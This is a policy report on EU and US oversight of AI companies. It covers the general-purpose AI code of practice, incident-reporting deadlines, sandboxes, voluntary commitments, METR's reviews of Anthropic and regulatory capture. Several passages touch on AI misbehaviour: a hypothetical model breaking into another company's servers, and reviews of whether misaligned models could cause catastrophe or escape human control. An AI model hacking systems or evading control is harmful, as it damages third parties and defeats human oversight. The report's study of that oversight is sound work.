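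A table saves work only if it records partial matches as partial. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories must send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. One exception applies if the model's capabilities, its tendencies, and the tools and access it has are all unchanged. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the code, has a similar exception for a model whose capabilities have not "materially changed". This wording adds "materially" and leaves out the tendencies and the tools. It may be only shorthand, but an official should ask about the difference, which a tick in that row of the table would hide.

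### Technical standards and why they are late

Harmonised standards have more legal force than any other text that companies help to write. The Commission requests them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, where experts sent by national bodies draft them and invite public comments. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law, and a regulator who disagrees has to prove otherwise. Companies may still comply without following the standard.

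The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and in October 2025 they shortened their procedures, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The delay gave companies their best argument for postponing the high-risk rules.

Some of the delay is ordinary, since the national delegations work by consensus and most of the experts have other jobs. AI standards are also harder to write than most because their content is partly a matter of policy. Engineers can specify how strong the guard on a saw must be. For recruitment software, they can specify how to measure whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, but they cannot use engineering methods to determine how large a difference the law should tolerate. That depends on the law's aims, which a standards committee has no special authority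 to decide. A standard could define the measurement and leave the limit to legislators or courts. Companies would then have less certainty than they want, because they would know how to test their products but not what result they need.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a product for a limited time under the regulator's supervision. The company applies with a specific product and agrees with the regulator on a plan that sets out the legal questions to examine and the tests to run. The regulator gives guidance as problems arise and can stop the work if it finds a serious risk that cannot be reduced. At the end, the regulator writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence when it seeks approval for the product.

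The AI Act exempts sandbox participants from its fines if they follow the plan and the guidance in good faith, but they must still compensate anyone they harm. Each member state must take part in at least one sandbox, and the AI Omnibus moved the deadline for this from August 2026 to August 2027.

Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025. It later published 16 guides to the Act that drew on this work. Without published guides, sandbox participants learn how the regulator interprets the law but their competitors do not. Sandboxes work better for a small firm's single medical product than for a general-purpose model, which has far too many uses to examine in one project.

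### Compliance dialogues

The AI Office relies on talks with the largest model providers. Since August 2025, it has held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office calls these dialogues the "first tool of choice" and expected to intensify them after its enforcement powers began. It keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

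Talks are quick, and engineers can use them to explain problems that a lawyer would leave out of a formal reply. But other companies and the public do not learn what the office accepted, and a company may later defend a practice by claiming that officials knew about it and did not object. EU courts protect a company's expectations about how an authority will act only if the authority gave a precise assurance, so officials should keep minutes that record what they have not approved.

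Some campaigners think the office should rely less on talks. Before the powers began, researchers and civil society groups sent a letter urging the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The office sent its first formal requests within three weeks, so it did not rely on dialogue alone.

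### How experts drafted the general-purpose AI code

The AI Act left the details of the model providers' duties to a code of practice. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the European Commission, the process began in July 2024 and drew more than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society, rightsholders and governments. They sent over 1,600 written submissions in three rounds and took part in 40 workshops.

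The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final text has 10, partly because the drafters merged some. The code was due by 2 May 2025 under the AI Act but appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply.

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a model documentation form that the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as "user-friendly". The form marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The copyright chapter commits signatories to a policy for respecting EU copyright law, which includes obeying websites' machine-readable instructions not to collect their content. These two chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models.

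The chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of the most capable models. A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will identify, test and reduce systemic risks. The signatory sets its own risk tiers, describes the safeguards each would require, and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. Before releasing a model, it carries out a full assessment, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and gives the AI Office a report explaining its decision. It must also protect the model from theft, put named people in charge of risk, and report serious incidents.

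Two signatories can therefore follow the same procedure and accept different amounts of risk, as long as each justifies its choice. This made agreement possible among companies that disagree about how dangerous AI is. It also leaves the AI Office to judge each justification, which takes the technical knowledge that the office has least of. The code defines "best practice" as what providers of such models accept as best. This definition keeps the code up to date without amendments, but if every provider tests too little, inadequate testing will count as best practice.

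### What signing brings

The AI Office concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers that have not signed must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the code's measures one by one. They can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that signs only some chapters loses the benefits of signing for the others. The Commission can also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

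Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to argue that it complies with the AI Act, but the company can still be found in breach. The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, and according to the code itself, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it describes it as a presumption of conformity.

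Any signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign the new version. If some decline, the office could be supervising companies under different versions.

### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 full signatories, down from 28 in an earlier version. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Eight little-known firms, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, no longer appeared, and one new firm did. The Commission probably removed firms that do not develop general-purpose models, since no major developer left. The best-known Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are not on the list.

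Some signatories had reservations. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* made the company's signature conditional on the AI Board approving the text. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, according to Khayat's *AI Act a look back at the controversial publication*. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and said the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*). The Commission answers that the code creates no obligations and only helps companies meet the ones they already have.

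The code does not bind Meta, which must obey the Act whether it signs or not and may choose its own methods of complying. But the Commission expects non-signatories to compare their measures with the code, so in practice it becomes a standard for them too. Meta's complaint about uncertainty is less convincing, because a company that does not sign is less certain of what the AI Office will accept. Meta had still not signed a year later.

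xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It therefore has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. The prospect of less scrutiny and smaller fines does put pressure on companies to sign, but it doesn't force them to. Meta refused outright, and there is no public sign that the Commission has punished it for that.

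### The code since August 2026

In the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission could begin to fine providers. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. According to Mätzler, the office's first requests for information show that it expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with all three chapters in another way.

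Although more than a thousand people helped draft the code, officials and companies are still working out what it means. The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently. In October 2026, 15 months after the code was published, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The legal analysis interprets the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. It finds the greatest need for clarification in a central measure, which divides responsibility into four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it, and giving assurance that the process works.

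### One duty in three texts

The duty to report serious incidents shows how a law, a code and a company's own framework fit together.

| Text | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" |
| Code, Commitment 9 | First report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm |
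| OpenAI's framework, section 2.6 | Investigate the incident, decide whether a law requires a report, and send it "within the required deadlines" |

Suppose a provider learns on 1 June that its model has broken into another company's servers. Under the code, it must send a first report by 6 June covering what happened, the harm, the model's role and the provider's response. The root cause analysis can come later. The provider must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

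OpenAI's framework contains none of these dates. It covers both California's law and the EU's code, and California generally allows 15 days, so a single deadline would have been wrong for one of them. A team that worked to the Californian deadline would report on 16 June, ten days late for Europe. The published document is also only a summary, and the AI Office has access to the full framework, which may give the dates. Their absence here is therefore weak evidence of a problem.

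Under the code, the reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. OpenAI's framework describes an investigation, then a decision on whether the incident is reportable, and then a report that draws on the investigation. If the investigation takes two weeks, the company could follow its own procedure and still miss the five-day deadline. An official should ask who decides whether an incident is reportable, and how many hours after the first alert.

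The three texts also don't make clear which incidents count. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code also mentions cyberattacks, which the Act's definition does not, but it gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A provider could therefore argue that it didn't have to report a break-in that caused no damage. On this point, Meta's objection that the code goes beyond the Act has some merit.

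The question has already come up over the RubyGems incident, which OpenAI did not formally report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require reporting. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the later attack on Hugging Face reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The AI Office could remove much of the doubt by publishing guidance with examples of reportable break-ins. OpenAI and the office would need to agree only on which events to report, even if they disagreed about how dangerous the models are.

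## Judging whether cooperation changes what companies do

OpenAI had signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI but filed no report on the RubyGems incident. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do. To judge a cooperative scheme, an official needs evidence of how companies behave and some idea of what they would have done without it.

### A test for cooperative schemes

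The first step is to write down the promised conduct before looking at any results. A usable record states who must act, what they must do and by when, such as "report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days". A promise of "advancing privacy", which AI companies made to the White House in 2023, is too vague to test because almost any company could claim to have kept it.

The next step is to look for evidence that the company did not produce, such as a regulator's tests, court files or researchers' samples. If the company's own reports are the only evidence, the promise should be recorded as unverified.

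The next step is to compare the members with companies that did not join, and each member with its own earlier conduct. Careful companies join schemes more readily than careless ones, so members may look better even if the scheme changed nothing.

Finally, the assessment should cover what happened after a breach. If a company broke its promise and nobody investigated, the other members learned that they could do the same. A lack of known breaches may mean that members kept their promises or that nobody checked.

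A study of the American chemical industry shows why it matters to compare companies that cooperate with those that don't. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies set up Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental practice that at first had no outside checks or penalties. In 2000 the management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members, using pollution figures that US law required both to report, and found that members were improving more slowly. Toxic emissions were falling across the industry, so an official who looked only at members would probably have credited the code with the decline.

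### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models, protect their weights and mark AI-generated content. Apple joined in 2024. A year after the first signatures, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024, using 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments.

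The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, and a company has a security reason not to describe how it guards its weights. High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies scored 100% on marking AI-generated images and audio, but eight of the 16 made no models that produce either.

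Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. If each of them gave a "yes" about 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about 50.2% by chance, so Cohen's kappa was roughly:

(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

Agreement between scorers was moderate, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. Small differences between companies' scores therefore mean little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large to be the result of inconsistent scoring.

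Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the White House commitments, so they could not tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven original signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined two months later scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already matched the commitments more closely. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments, and a company that ignored them risked only its reputation.

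### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks saying which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would respond to them. Anyone can check whether a company has published one, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not. Of the other 12, Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023 and Google published its first days before the summit, so the Seoul promise can explain at most nine of the frameworks.

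*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest detailed scores, rating the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

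The researchers scored what companies wrote, not what they did, against an ideal that goes well beyond the Seoul text and that SaferAI, the researchers' own organisation, helped to develop. Anthropic's score therefore does not mean that it kept a third of its promises. More useful for a regulator is the finding that the wording often gives outsiders nothing to check. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and some weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

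Companies now have more to lose by writing a precise framework. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and the EU's code requires signatories to give theirs to the AI Office. These rules make it riskier for companies to break their promises, but may also lead them to promise less, as companies have already done in Europe on disinformation.

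### The EU's disinformation code

Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first companies to sign the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. Two years later, the Commission found that the code lacked common definitions, adequate ways to measure success and independent monitoring. A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, and each company chose which to accept.

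Twitter, now X, filed a thin report under the new code in early 2023, and the Commission criticised it publicly. The company left the code that May. It faced no penalty for leaving, but Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, warned that its legal duties would remain. The Commission later included X's measures against information manipulation in its DSA case, and that part is still undecided.

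On 1 July 2025 the disinformation code became a code of conduct under the DSA, and independent auditors now have to check whether very large platforms keep the commitments they accept. In the months before the change, companies dropped many of their commitments. Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into Search or YouTube. Democracy Reporting International, the group that had sued X for election data, found that large platforms had withdrawn from 31% of the measures they accepted in 2022. Both the coming audits and US politics gave companies a reason to promise less. Meta had just ended its American fact-checking programme as Trump returned to office. The 31% figure does not show how much of the withdrawal was due to each cause.

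In September 2025 the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback published a comparison of six platforms in four EU countries. Its researchers searched for posts on subjects that attract misinformation, such as health and the war in Ukraine, and weighted each post by how many people had seen it.

| Platform | Position on the code | Approximate share of misleading content in the sample |
|---|---|---|
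| TikTok | Signatory | 20% |
| Facebook | Signatory | 13% |
| X | Left in 2023 | 11% |
| YouTube | Signatory | 8% |
| Instagram | Signatory | 8% |
| LinkedIn | Signatory | 2% |

Two signatories did worse than X, so these figures don't support the claim that membership keeps misinformation down, but they don't show that the code failed either. People use LinkedIn to look for work, which probably explains its score better than any commitment does. A fairer test would have started before May 2023 and used the same method throughout to measure how each platform changed after X left.

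### What studies of financial sandboxes measure

The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes follow a model from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first large one in 2016 and reported a year later that about 90% of the firms in its first group had continued towards a wider launch. Giulio Cornelli and other economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that firms entering the British sandbox raised about 15% more capital than firms that had not. Their probability of raising any capital rose by half, and they were more likely to survive and file patents.

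These results matter to a government that wants more start-ups, but they do not show whether the firms later obeyed the law. Investors may treat a place in the sandbox as a sign of official approval, so a sandbox could attract money to a product that still harms its customers.

A better study would follow accepted and rejected applicants for several years and count corrective orders, upheld complaints and serious incidents in both groups. Regulators choose the more promising applicants, which would bias the comparison, so one with too many qualified applicants could allocate the last places by lottery. The study would also need many firms. Suppose 20% of firms would normally break the rules and a sandbox cut that to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 200 firms in each group:

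(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.1² ≈ 196

Spain's first sandbox had 12 systems, so member states would have to record the same outcomes and pool their data to have enough cases to judge whether cooperation changes what companies do. They could agree to do this before the August 2027 deadline for joining a sandbox.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can sometimes check a company's promises directly. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR, an evaluation group, has reviewed parts of them. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models that automate AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Two later reviews, of the August report or topics it covered, show how much the terms of access matter.

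| | Review of 20 October 2026 | Assessment of 5 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | Benchmark scores of unreleased models, internal training metrics and about 15 staff interviews |
| Anthropic's power over publication | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
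| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | A majority of the evidence METR found most informative |

In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, though they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have blocked that sentence but let them publish it.

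The November work found a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written internally. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement may have been true, but it hid how close the company was to its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low and found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

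Five days later, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's review may have influenced the announcement, but the timing does not prove it.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which is that the details could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, since the evidence METR saw included internal training metrics. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted details, which is more than most auditors' clients allow. The project was also small for its subject. Bot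 Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, without pay from Anthropic.

On 15 October, while the November assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team wider access, similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. However, it can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

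Critics doubt that this amounts to oversight. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw, and is too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but it still published unwelcome findings in October and November. The objection about access is harder to answer, because a reviewer who fears losing access may soften a judgement without anyone noticing.

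Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders need to see and debate the evidence about AI risk, and that a trusted reviewer's verdict cannot replace that debate. Financial auditors can check accounts against settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might escape human control. Her point also applies to the auditors that companies are hiring under the White House accord.

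The AI Office could use its powers to demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment if it needed it to check compliance. But it would have to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public would still depend on the office's judgement.

### How companies can capture a regulator

An official who works closely with companies may come to see the problem as they do, which is one form of regulatory capture and can happen without bribery or bad faith. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes AI as especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators have to ask those companies how it works.

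Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of corporate influence on AI policy in the United States. The experts worried most about missing or weak regulation, and about rules that favour some goals at the expense of others.

| Channel of influence | How it works | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
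| Advocacy | Lobbying officials and legislators | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Choosing what regulators and the public learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to prestigious companies and people | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

A lobbying register records only part of companies' advocacy and hardly any of their other channels of influence. But the interview counts reflect experts' opinions, and an expert's mention of a channel does not show that it changed a law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that other interests, such as lawyers and media companies, could also sway an AI regulator. The claim about lobbying is compatible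 with the interviews, since the experts mostly feared too little regulation.

The best-documented European example is the drafting of the general-purpose AI code. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that model providers had attended their own workshops with the experts leading the drafting. Most other participants had less direct access and, in some meetings, could do little more than vote for questions online. The difference stems partly from the AI Act, which lets the AI Office invite providers to help draw up codes and gives civil society a supporting role.

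Unequal access does not prove that the companies got what they wanted. The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final code left it off the list of four risks that every signatory must assess, which include cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies gained from the shorter list, but the drafters could argue that discrimination did not belong on it, because the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models and much simpler software can discriminate. The companies did not get everything, since the drafters kept outside evaluation and short reporting deadlines, and Meta refused to sign.

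### Cooperation with sanctions in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres, an economist and lawyer, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed a way for regulators to cooperate with companies without being captured by them. The regulator begins with persuasion. If the company does not respond, the regulator moves up a pyramid of increasingly severe measures, from a warning to a penalty and finally the loss of its licence. When the company starts to comply, the regulator becomes cooperative again.

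The approach depends on detection. Suppose a provider can save €50 million by secretly skipping safety tests. If the AI Office finds out, it treats the provider with suspicion for three years, and the extra requests and inspections cost €15 million a year. Ignoring interest, the provider would lose €45 million even if the office were certain to discover the breach, so withdrawing cooperation is not enough. Add a €200 million fine and the total rises to €245 million. The provider would then lose by cheating if the chance of discovery were above about 20%:

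50 / 245 ≈ 0.20

Research on American factories supports the emphasis on surveillance. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied factories that had promised the US Environmental Protection Agency to police themselves. They found in 2010 that factories were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely, and if no one had explicitly threatened them with sanctions when they made it. Both findings fit the pyramid quite well, since under it officials keep checking but do not start with a threat.

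Ayres and Braithwaite thought friendly regulators would still be at risk of capture, so they wanted public-interest groups to take part. Such a group would see all the information the regulator had, join its negotiations with the company, and be able to take the company to court if the regulator did not act. The EU meets some of these conditions.

| Condition | Position in the EU in early December 2026 |
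|---|---|
| Officials try cooperation first | Met: the AI Office holds compliance dialogues and supervises signatories through the code |
| Sanctions rise in steps | Met in law, from requests to fines and recalls; no public sign yet of a fine on a model provider |
| Groups see the regulator's information | Largely unmet for AI models; partly met for platforms, through published audits and researchers' access to data |
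| Groups join the negotiations | Partly met when experts drafted the code; unmet in the compliance dialogues |
| Groups can enforce the law | Partly met: approved consumer organisations can sue over breaches that harm consumers, but only companies that build on a model have a specific right to complain to the AI Office about its provider |

The information condition is the hardest to meet for AI, because a group that saw everything would also see how to defeat a model's safeguards. The industry can also capture these groups. METR has received access and free computing from several AI companies and also gives technical assistance to the AI Office, so the regulator and the companies partly rely on the same small pool of experts. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting groups compete for the role, so that a rival could replace one that grew too close to the industry. The AI Office could start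 by giving several vetted groups access to different parts of a file. After each round of dialogues, it could also publish which practices it had accepted and rejected, without the details that would help an attacker.
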